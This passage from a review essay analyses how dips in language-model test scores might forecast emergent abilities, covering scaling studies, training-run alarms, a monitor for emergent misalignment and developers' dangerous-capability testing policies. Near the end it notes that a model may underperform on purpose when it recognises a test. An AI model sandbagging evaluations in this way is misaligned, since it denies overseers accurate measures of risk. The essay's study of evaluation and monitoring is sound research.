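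Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested this account by measuring the two skills separately. Let t₁ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary questions, without "not", and t₂ its accuracy at telling ordinary questions from negated ones, where guessing gives 0.5. They convert t₂ into a score s = (t₂ − 0.5)/0.5, which is meant to be the probability that the model treats a negated question differently. The expected accuracy on negated questions is then

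t = t₁s + (1 − t₁)(1 − s).

When s is 0, the formula reduces to 1 − t₁, so everything the model learns about beagles lowers its score. When s is 1, it equals t₁. The table compares the formula with the measured scores of five OpenAI models.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Telling the two kinds apart | Negated questions, by formula | Negated questions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
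| curie | 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula predicts the right shape but a deeper dip and a stronger recovery than the models had. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 17 to 29 points. Recognising a negated question is evidently not the same as answering it correctly. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the formula to explain trends, not to predict exact scores. The last two models are also later versions of davinci, so new training methods may have contributed more to the recovery than size did.

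If the account is right, scores fall because t₁ rises and recover once s rises. A family of models in which s never rises would show only decline, while one in which even the smallest model handles "not" correctly would show only improvement. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on sentences labelled as favourable or unfavourable and varied how many of the labels contained "not". When one label in 10,000 contained it, larger models did worse on negated sentences. At one in 1,000, the curve was U-shaped, and at one in 100 it rose throughout. The model size at which scores recovered therefore depended on the training data for a skill that played no part in the fall, as in the theory of broad patterns and exceptions.

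Directly testing the second skill, telling the two kinds of question apart, would also have given little warning. Davinci scored 51%, about the level of guessing, and the next version scored 95%. But adding a hint to the prompt raised davinci's score to 94%, so the model at the bottom of the dip could already tell the questions apart when prompted suitably.

PaLM's scores on Negation QA support the same conclusion. The 62-billion-parameter model got 29% right with the standard prompt, PaLM's lowest score. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, the same model got 69%. The 8-billion-parameter model got only 53% with that prompt. An evaluator who had tried several prompts would have found the ability one model size earlier than one who waited for the standard score to recover. The drop could have been a reason to try other prompts, but an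 evaluator who tried them on every task would have found the ability without that warning.

### How often larger models do worse on ordinary tests

The contest selected tasks for their declines, so it can't show how common declines are. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) looked for declines in standard tests of models that answer questions about images. It compared 19 models from four families on every category of question in eight benchmarks. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family by at least five questions.

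Many of these cases could be due to chance. Only 133 of them reached the usual 5% level of significance, and comparing that many pairs of equally good models could easily produce as many. From smallest to largest, the eight models in one family scored 28%, 48%, 45%, 31%, 52%, 59%, 62% and 28% on mechanics of materials. These percentages are consistent with a 29-question test, which has a standard error of about 9 points, so some of the variation is probably noise. Other declines are too large to be noise, such as one on a 150-question jigsaw test, where a model with 4 billion parameters got 84% right and one with 30 billion got 60%, though the larger one uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

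Few of the declines lasted across a whole family. Among the combinations of family and question type with at least one decline, 87% had curves that went both up and down. One family has only two models, too few to show whether a drop is followed by a recovery. In the other three, Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest model with the largest and found the smallest ahead by five questions or more in 9 of 666 comparisons. A drop from one size to the next is therefore usually temporary in these families. But this makes the drop a poor predictor, because a forecaster could ignore drops, always predict that the smallest model won't lead the largest by that much, and be right 99% of the time.

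### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used dips in performance across model sizes to forecast later improvement. They studied multiple-choice tests on which accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of training computation and then climbs. They propose that accuracy stays flat because opposite trends on easy and hard questions offset each other, and that extending both trends predicts the climb before it starts. They tested this method, called Slice-and-Sandwich, on 56 openly available models.

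The method needs a finer measure than accuracy. For each question, let p be the probability of the right answer as a share of the probability that the model gives to all the listed options. The score is −(1 − p)², which is 0 for a perfect answer and about −0.56 for an even guess among four options. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Choose a threshold, the amount of training computation at which accuracy starts to climb, and set aside all models above it.
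2. Average each question's score over the remaining models, and sort the questions into an easy, a medium and a hard third.
3. Plot the scores of the easy and hard thirds against the logarithm of training computation, and fit a curve to each. Hard questions get a quadratic, which can fall and then rise. Easy questions get a polynomial of degree five, which can rise, fall and rise again.
4. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them, on the assumption that the medium third lies in between.
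5. Convert the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models.

Suppose the easy third improves from −0.50 to −0.40 while the hard third worsens from −0.62 to −0.72, and both then return to where they began. Their average stays at −0.56 throughout, so a graph of it is flat. The average starts to climb only when the easy questions stop getting worse and both thirds improve together.

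Wu and Lo found such patterns, some of them mild, on six tests where accuracy climbs suddenly, but not on three where it improves steadily. They used their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, to make forecasts for four of the six, and compared these with a common alternative, an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) fitted to the accuracy of the same smaller models. On MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the climb and the sigmoid missed it. On arithmetic problems, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, the sigmoid stayed flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the climb but put it somewhat too high. The fourth test was Persian-QA. Wu and Lo judge their method better overall, but they support this with graphs and give no average errors, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The sigmoid is also easy to beat here, since scores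 near chance contain almost no information about when they will start to rise.

### Problems with the forecast

The most serious problem is that Wu and Lo set the threshold by hand, after looking at the accuracy of all 56 models. They put it at roughly 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for Persian-QA. The method therefore takes the start of the climb as given and predicts only what happens next. An evaluator with only small models would not know how far the largest one was below the threshold.

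Wu and Lo also tested forecasts from data that stop earlier. On MMLU, stopping at about 2 × 10²² operations, or 37% less computation, made the degree-five curve forecast poorly. A cubic still worked there, but on Persian-QA it was too flat at every cut-off they tried, and nobody could have known in advance which curve to use for each test.

The choice of curves also partly determines the forecast. A quadratic that has fallen and begun to rise will keep rising faster and faster, as will a degree-five curve that ends on an upswing. Wu and Lo acknowledge that they chose the degrees to match the shapes they expected. Curves of degree four or six for the hard questions, and degree seven for the easy ones, gave poor forecasts.

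Another problem is that the same small models determine which questions count as hard and provide the trend on those questions. Because the sorting selects questions that most of these models got wrong, models that resemble the majority will look especially bad on the hard third and especially good on the easy third. Unusual models at either end of the size range will score closer to the middle on both. This alone could produce a U-shape on the hard questions and an inverted U on the easy ones. One remedy would be to sort the questions with some model families and plot the curves with others.

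Guessing can produce the same pattern if models become more confident without learning anything. Imagine five models of increasing size that know none of the answers to a four-option test. For each question they all favour the same option, for some superficial reason, and it is right a quarter of the time. Only the probability they put on the favourite changes. The questions with a right favourite then fill three-quarters of the easy third, and the scores are:

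| Model | Probability of the favourite | Easy third | Hard third | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 25% | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.43 | −0.64 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 70% | −0.27 | −0.81 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.43 | −0.64 | −0.54 |
| 5 (largest) | 25% | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |

As confidence grows, scores rise on the easy third and fall on the hard third, and both changes reverse as confidence falls. The average score barely changes, and accuracy stays at 25% throughout. A quadratic fitted to the hard third's scores would predict −0.32 for a sixth model and a perfect score for a seventh, even though no model in the family has learned anything.

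Some of Wu and Lo's examples look like this. They list the probabilities that three Pythia models gave to the options in twelve MMLU questions. The most probable option averaged 44% for the model with 70 million parameters, 57% for the one with 160 million and 33% for the one with 1 billion. Much of the apparent recovery on the hard questions comes from the largest model moving back towards equal probabilities for all the options. Twelve questions chosen to illustrate a pattern can't show how common this is, but the same check would be easy to run on all of MMLU.

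Growing confidence can't explain why both groups improve together above the threshold, which requires some real knowledge of the answers. It also can't change accuracy within a group while the models' preferred answers stay the same. When Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with accuracy, the easiest questions still showed a rise and a fall, so the preferred answers must have changed. Accuracy on the hardest questions fell to nearly 0% and stayed there, with no clear recovery before the climb. Distractors could cause that fall. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow", and small models gave the right answer the lowest probability of the four. But they gave 29% each to the answer that ignores the "doesn't" and to another wrong answer, so even this example is weak evidence that the negation misled them.

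The dip also depends on how one measures probability. On arithmetic and Persian-QA, it disappears when the score uses the raw probability of the right answer instead of its share among the options. Like accuracy, the share can fall even as the right answer becomes more probable, if the wrong options gain probability faster. Wu and Lo prefer the share because it tracks accuracy more closely and can distinguish a model that is guessing from one that is drawn to a wrong option. They also note that the raw scores on these two tests rise without a sudden jump and are easier to forecast.

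A good check on the method would be to mark a random option as correct for each question and repeat the five steps. No model can learn random answers, so any U-shape that still appeared would come from preferences the models share, and any predicted improvement would be a false alarm.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues used another forecasting method, which doesn't depend on a dip in performance. They *fine-tuned* small models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task they wanted to forecast. A model that scores at chance when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may beat chance after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on more examples lets weaker models do so. They measured how the number of examples shifts the point at which models start to beat chance, then extrapolated to estimate when this will happen without fine-tuning.

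Snell and colleagues describe performance as

A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score before onset and A is how fast performance improves afterwards. Performance stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of onset. With D fine-tuning examples, they model this point as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

and fit k, α and C to the results for many amounts of data. To forecast the onset without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

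They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted onset was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in units of loss. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Benchmark | Extra training computation between the forecast and onset |
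|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Unlike Slice-and-Sandwich, this forecast produces its own estimate of the onset. It can be made while every score is still at chance, and it needs only one series of checkpoints. But a margin of 0.1 in loss is substantial. In a later example, Snell and colleagues put the onset 0.15 below the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters, and a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. The forecasts have also been inconsistent. On GSM8K, one narrowly failed even though an earlier one, made with less data, had succeeded.

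Snell and colleagues also tested this method in hindsight. All four abilities had already appeared in the larger models, so the tests can't show how often the method would predict an onset that never comes. They also judged the formula on the same four benchmarks they used to compare versions of it. The 325-billion-parameter estimate was a real forecast, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion. It was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16%. Snell and colleagues could not verify the forecast, because that would have required a much larger Llama 2 model trained on the same data.

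They also don't know why fine-tuning brings the onset forward. It may speed up a change already under way inside the model, or only bring out an ability that is already there. They expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent, since a few hundred examples may not be enough to teach the combination.

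## Forecasts scored for lead time and false alarms

Few researchers have scored an early warning for both lead time and false alarms. Howe made the most complete attempt, forecasting when small networks will learn to continue repeated sequences. Others doubt that anyone can make such forecasts, because the timing seems partly random.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Training runs with identical settings can end very differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training examples. At many network sizes, the 200 networks split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers measured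 loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric did not cause it.

A split between successful and failed runs can produce a false dip across model sizes. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues saw average accuracy fall over a range of sizes, while the average of the successful runs did not fall. For example, if successful runs score 90% and failed runs 10% at every size, and the share of successful runs goes from 50% to 30% to 80% as models grow, the overall average goes from 50% to 34% to 74%. Most comparisons of large models have only one run per size, so a dip may mean only that the medium-sized model had an unlucky random seed.

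The time of onset also varies between seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes on continuing a repeated list of digits. All the runs with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but at different times, and some smaller models never did. In the run they examined closely, the probability of the right digit stayed very low until onset and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. When the researchers copied attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability, so it had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

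This randomness rules out precise forecasts based on a run's settings alone. Howe cites a formula by Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox that uses factors such as the batch size and the statistics of the training text to predict when a model will learn to continue repeated sequences. It predicts the same time for every seed. Forecasts based on measurements taken during each run might still be better.

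Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, argue that some abilities appear without a measurable warning signal. They analysed a one-layer network that learns to copy the preceding token. The network can either spread its attention evenly over the sequence or concentrate it on that token. With softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, concentrating attention abruptly becomes the better solution once there is enough training data. The network jumps to it with no earlier signal, which makes the onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". With a simpler, linear form of attention, fluctuations grow before the network starts to use the sequence at all, and copying then develops gradually. However, the theory compares networks trained on different amounts of data, not successive moments in one run. It also gives a formula for the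 amount of data the jump requires, so one could calculate the onset in this toy case without observing a precursor.

### The component that forms first

An induction head depends on a *previous-token head*, which adds to each position information about the token just before it. Suppose that a text mentions "Rosa Klein" and later repeats "Rosa". The previous-token head records at the position of "Klein" that "Rosa" came before. In a later layer, the induction head uses this information to find "Klein" and raise its probability as the next token. A network with only one layer can't combine the two steps.

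The previous-token head performs the copying that Lavie and colleagues analysed. Even if that head forms without warning, its appearance could be an early sign of the induction head.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) compared the steps at which the previous-token score and the induction score passed 0.5 in five Pythia models, and fitted a ratio of 1.241 between them. Dong then used this fixed ratio to predict the onset of induction in six other Pythia models. All six predictions fell within a 25% tolerance set in advance, with a median error of 5%. Predictions based on 200 randomly chosen attention heads had an error of 42.5%. OLMo-1B, from a different model family, had a ratio of 1.244.

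Dong presents this as a counterexample to Lavie's and Baherwani's claims, but it doesn't refute Lavie's theory, which is about the earlier component. The six successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because five of the six models were Pythia models trained on the same deduplicated text. Howe tested five Pythia models and found that all acquired the ability by the same checkpoint. They had barely begun to acquire it at step 512 and had it at step 1,000, with no public checkpoint in between, so Dong had to interpolate the onset dates. Always guessing step 677, without examining the model, would give an error of at most 32% for any onset in that gap.

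Dong's experiments on small networks also suggest that the timing of some onsets is inherently hard to predict. With 60 seeds per setting, the waiting time on easy tasks varied by only about 7% of its average. On the hardest tasks it was nearly memoryless, so the chance of onset in the next 100 steps was about the same however long the network had trained. If the wait is fully memoryless, 90% of waits last between 5% and 300% of the average. In that case, a precursor could show that the last stage had begun, but not when it would end.

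### Howe's forecasts

Howe avoided the problem of sparse checkpoints by training new networks and testing them often. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token influences the next and some stretches repeat. The distance between a stretch and its repetition varied, so copying from a fixed number of positions back would not work.

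A network reached onset when repetition improved its predictions by at least 2 nats on two tests in a row. An improvement of 2 nats makes the right token about 7.4 times as probable. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

The 30 onsets came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, each 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, with a median of 975. The alarm based on training loss gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, even though Howe chose its threshold in hindsight.

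Without the alarm, someone who had seen these runs could always predict onset at step 6,525, the midpoint of the range, and be wrong by up to 875 steps. Predicting onset 975 steps after the alarm reduces the maximum error to 150 steps. Howe also used 15 of the runs to set an interval about 300 steps wide, and it contained the onset in all 15 other runs.

Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on new runs with different settings:

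| What changed | Forecast of onset | Onsets within the forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network and less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | none |
| A new artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | none |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | none |

The forecast in the last row multiplies the alarm step by a ratio instead of adding a fixed number of steps, because the fixed number failed in other experiments. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In a typical run with either change, forecasting onset 975 steps after the alarm would have been more than 1,200 steps too early. The ratio of the alarm step to the onset step varied less. Its median across 80 runs was 84.3%, so onset typically came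 at about 1.19 times the alarm step.

For example, if the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the rule predicts onset at step 5,950 (5,000 × 1.19), with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. A developer would have between 550 and 1,800 steps to respond.

This flexibility makes the forecast less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the range is 1,375 steps wide, while all 30 onsets in the main experiment fell within 1,750 steps of one another. A developer who repeats a run with the same settings would therefore learn little from the ratio rule that earlier runs hadn't already shown. The rule is more useful when changed settings speed up or slow down learning. Howe has no tested explanation for the ratio of 1.19. It is close to Dong's 1.241, but they used different thresholds, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

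### Runs in which the ability cannot form

The alarm preceded onset in all 30 runs of the main experiment. To measure false alarms, Howe trained ten more networks on the same language without repetition, which left them nothing to learn induction from, and five networks with only one layer. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

Howe had expected some false alarms among the ten, but there were none. The current token was enough to predict the next one in this language, so a previous-token head had no use without repetition. Howe therefore designed a second language in which the next token also depends on the one before the current token, so a previous-token head helps even if nothing repeats. In the second language, all ten blocked networks set off the alarm, at steps between 650 and 4,400. After an alarm at step 4,400, the ratio rule would have predicted onset at about step 5,240 for an ability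 that the network could not acquire.

As a remedy, Howe also required a second sign at the same test, a slight improvement in copying. The combined alarm gave no false alarms on the ten blocked networks in either language. In the second language, it also ranked ten successful runs perfectly and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

The slight improvement in copying is the closest thing in these experiments to a behavioural warning, but it performed poorly on its own. In the first language, its timing had a correlation of −0.03 with onset. In the second, it gave brief false alarms in two of the ten successful runs. Howe concludes that the timing can be predicted from the network's internal components but not from its early behaviour. The combined alarm complicates this conclusion because it goes off only once both signs are present. In the second language the previous-token head tends to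 form early, so the behavioural sign may often have determined when the alarm went off. If so, behaviour can help predict timing in some settings but not in others.

Every signal Howe tried failed on other blocked runs. In grokking experiments on arithmetic, some networks built the internal structure needed to generalise but never generalised. They showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before onset, and no alarm could keep the false alarm rate to 5%. An evaluator who had studied only the successful runs would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

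Alarms can also fail when the training method changes. In Howe's grokking experiments on handwritten digits, an alarm that combined several measures gave 10,400 steps' notice, about 60% of the delay. It stopped working after Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer tracked progress. Another signal, based on the structure of the network's internal activity, seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to detect mainly the changes to the training rather than the approach of onset.

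Some runs without an onset would have succeeded with more training, so an alarm in one of them may be correct. Howe therefore deliberately blocked the ability from forming in some runs. The combined alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs of language models. However, an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would stay silent in 33 independent runs about 4% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 blocked runs without a false alarm.

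The forecasts cover one ability, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Public models with up to a billion parameters confirm the order of events but not the lead time. OLMo-2, for instance, had a previous-token head and no sign of induction at 1 billion tokens, but the next checkpoint Howe lists is at 21 billion. The onsets in the main experiment varied just enough to test a forecast. The latest came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, and Howe had set a minimum of 1.3 beforehand. Most abilities have no known precursor like the previous-token head, and developers of the largest models have no blocked copies to compare their runs with.

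### An alarm for harmful behaviour

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, applied similar scoring to a change that matters for safety. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Every ten training steps, the team measured a model's internal activity along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used four datasets to calibrate an alarm based on these measurements, and tested it on three others. They defined the onset of misalignment as the point at which more than 6% of the model's scored answers were misaligned.

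Of 36 test runs, 24 reached onset. The alarm came before onset in four of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero. None of the 12 runs that stayed below 6% set off the alarm.

When each checkpoint is scored separately, the same monitor is 98.1% accurate over 468 checkpoints. It wrongly flagged only five safe checkpoints, all in runs that later crossed the 6% line. At least four of those five must be the early alarms, because any alarm before onset falls on a checkpoint that is still safe. The accuracy score therefore counts the only alarms that gave any notice as mistakes. The monitor also depended on the model it was calibrated for, and without recalibration the same version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model.

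### A test that would score a dip

Nobody seems to have scored a behavioural dip for lead time and false alarms. Dong reports the nearest finding, that models score below chance before onset on every test in which they choose between given answers. Dong treats this as a correlation only. Tests of whether the precursor causes it were inconclusive, because other attention heads could do the same job. Dong also gives no lead time or false-alarm rate for the low scores. A model that never acquires the ability might also score below chance, as the OPT model did when it kept its wrong preferences on 24 patterns of English grammar.

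Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to measure how often a dip is a false alarm. Their networks learned to turn statements into questions, using either a shallow rule (move the first auxiliary verb) or a deeper one. When 10% of the relevant training sentences favoured the deeper rule, some of the 80 runs, each with a different random seed, ended at 0% on the test and others at 80 to 100%. Networks in both groups could fall below chance on a two-option test, so the failed runs would provide the comparison that studies of dips have lacked.

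The experiment could work as follows:

1. Train about 300 networks on this mix and test each one every few hundred steps on 2,000 two-option questions. If a fifth of them fail, that gives about 60 failed runs.
2. Train another 60 networks on a language in which questions really do follow the shallow rule. These can't acquire the deeper rule however long they train, whereas some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.
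3. Define two alarms in advance. One goes off when the score stays below 40% for three tests in a row, and the other when it then stays at least 5 points above its lowest value for three tests. Count 90% on three tests in a row as onset.
4. Use half of the runs to turn alarm times into forecasts with intervals, and score these on the other half. Then repeat the test with a new learning rate, without adjusting the rules.
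5. Compare the results with forecasts that ignore the dip, such as the median onset of earlier runs or a rise in the probability of the right answer.

The first alarm would probably sound in nearly every run. If it sounded in 95% of the successful runs and 90% of the failed ones, its hit rate would be excellent, but an alarm would raise the estimated chance of success only from 80% to 81%. The second alarm should better distinguish successful runs from failed ones, since performance should not recover in a network that keeps the shallow rule. But it might sound only shortly before onset, and its value as a warning depends entirely on that lead time.

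The successful runs would also show whether a dip helps predict when a capability will appear. If networks that reach their lowest score late also succeed late, the dip contains information that the median of earlier runs doesn't. A correlation near zero, like the one Howe found for early copying, would mean the dip doesn't help predict the timing, even if every successful network dipped first.

A test on this scale is affordable. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card, although Zhao and colleagues' networks are larger and train for 600,000 steps each.

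## What a dip could tell evaluators of dangerous capabilities

The developer of a large model would notice a dip only if it tested the model often enough, and the developer's safety rules determine how it responds to a low score.

### When developers test

The European Union's most detailed rules on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. The act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, developers of the most advanced models always assess the risks of large cyberattacks, mass manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

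These developers run light tests, which can be fully automated, at trigger points they choose, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development. Before release they carry out a full assessment, which requires them to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, for example by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts and giving it tools. They then usually update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. Only the light tests are frequent enough to reveal a dip, but they are also the most likely to show a false one, because they don't have to meet the standards of the full assessment and a poor prompt or a software fault can lower a score.

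According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the time limit between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in October 2024, because frequent testing left too little time for thorough tests and better methods. A fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) also triggered an assessment. If that were the only trigger, a dip would have to last while computation grew 64-fold to be certain of coinciding with three assessments. The agreement dip in the Pythia models lasted only from about step 128 to step 512, a fourfold increase. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds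 than those it has already analysed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes tests that the company runs before it deploys a model, some of which it uses to rule out that the model has reached a new level of risk. But OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This is a sensible way to handle dips, though OpenAI adopted it for other reasons.

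OpenAI has gradually extended its rules to the training period. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability, and during development too for a model at the "Critical" level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Evaluators could compare a model's scores with its earlier ones at each of these stages.

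None of these rules treats a falling score as a warning. Under the EU code, developers must estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached. They could use dips to make this estimate, but they would need evidence that dips improve it.

A low score can reduce a developer's duties. If a new model scores no higher than an earlier one that counts as a safe reference, the developer may be able to classify it as "similarly safe or safer" and skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates. The developer must also have no reason to think the new model is materially riskier, and must leave a margin for measurement errors. A model released during an unnoticed dip could meet these conditions, though the developer would have to assess it again if further training materially changed its abilities.

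Hillebrandt (2023) made an earlier proposal that is closer to an alarm in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*. Developers would run automatic tests at ever shorter intervals as training computation grows, and stop the run if they detect a kink or a discontinuity. Presumably either a sharp fall or a sudden improvement would count, so the rule doesn't depend on dips having special significance.

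### The jump in hacking ability in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful case because outside groups were already tracking how well models can hack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), called the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks a "step-change".

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus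 4.6. It was also the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Neither group reports a fall in scores before the jump. The early signs were that improvement was speeding up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Opus 4.6 had already brought a marked jump in February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Over six months, ability would grow 1.7-fold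 at the first rate and 2.4-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate.

The public scores could not have shown a dip during the training of Mythos Preview, because showing a fall and a recovery takes at least three scores and these cover only two checkpoints, which Epoch AI calls "early" and "April". The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better. The institute's first evaluation apparently used the early version, since the model it tested failed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which Epoch AI says the April version completed.

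Ten attempts per checkpoint are also too few to reveal a moderate change. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the older one. If both checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A fall from 6 to 3 would be equally weak evidence of a dip.

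A dip from one model to the next would also be hard to recognise, because the testing conditions changed between models. On the easier puzzles, the AI Security Institute averaged ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for models from GPT-5 on. On the attack simulation, some models had ten runs with the full budget of 100 million tokens and others had five. OpenAI redesigned its hacking puzzles between its o3 and GPT-5 models. In Epoch AI's index, a fall on one test can also disappear in the average.

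An attacker has to find a flaw as well as exploit it, and there is no useful series of measurements for finding flaws. Leading models already score close to the maximum on every test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knows of. Organisations recorded a far larger number of serious flaws after Mythos Preview appeared, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them, so the increase doesn't show how quickly models got better at finding them.

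Another possible jump followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The announcement contains no scores, so it doesn't show whether there was a dip.

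### Low scores with other causes

Many tests of dangerous abilities can't show a dip because a model has practically no chance of succeeding by guessing, and a score of zero can't fall. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. A developer whose model was at 0% would have seen no dip, whatever was happening inside the model.

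A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. A model that succeeds in 26% of attempts will still fail ten in a row about one time in 20. Partial credit helps with both problems. The AI Security Institute counts completed steps, and the ExploitBench test awards up to 16 points for progress towards exploiting each flaw, so evaluators can see a model get better or worse even if it never finishes an attack.

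Near the top of the scale, generous scoring can hide a fall in performance. On one set of puzzles, OpenAI gives credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model's chance of success per attempt drops from 30% to 20%, its expected score on a puzzle drops only from 98.6% to 93.1%.

Safety training can cause a dip in a model's scores without a dip in its ability. Suppose a model can do 40% of the tasks, and its developer then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. If it refuses 30% of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, its score falls to 28%. When evaluators later test a version without this training, the score returns to 40%. Under the EU code, evaluators get enough staff to look for refusals and software faults, as well as access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Refusals are usually easy to find by reading the model's answers.

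A change of prompt, tools or token budget is harder to spot, because the answers may just look worse. The best check is to run the previous checkpoint again under the new conditions. If its score drops by the same amount, the drop probably comes from the new conditions rather than a change in the model. A model may also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, and Hillebrandt suggests that a kink in its scores could be a sign of this.

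### How often an alarm would be right

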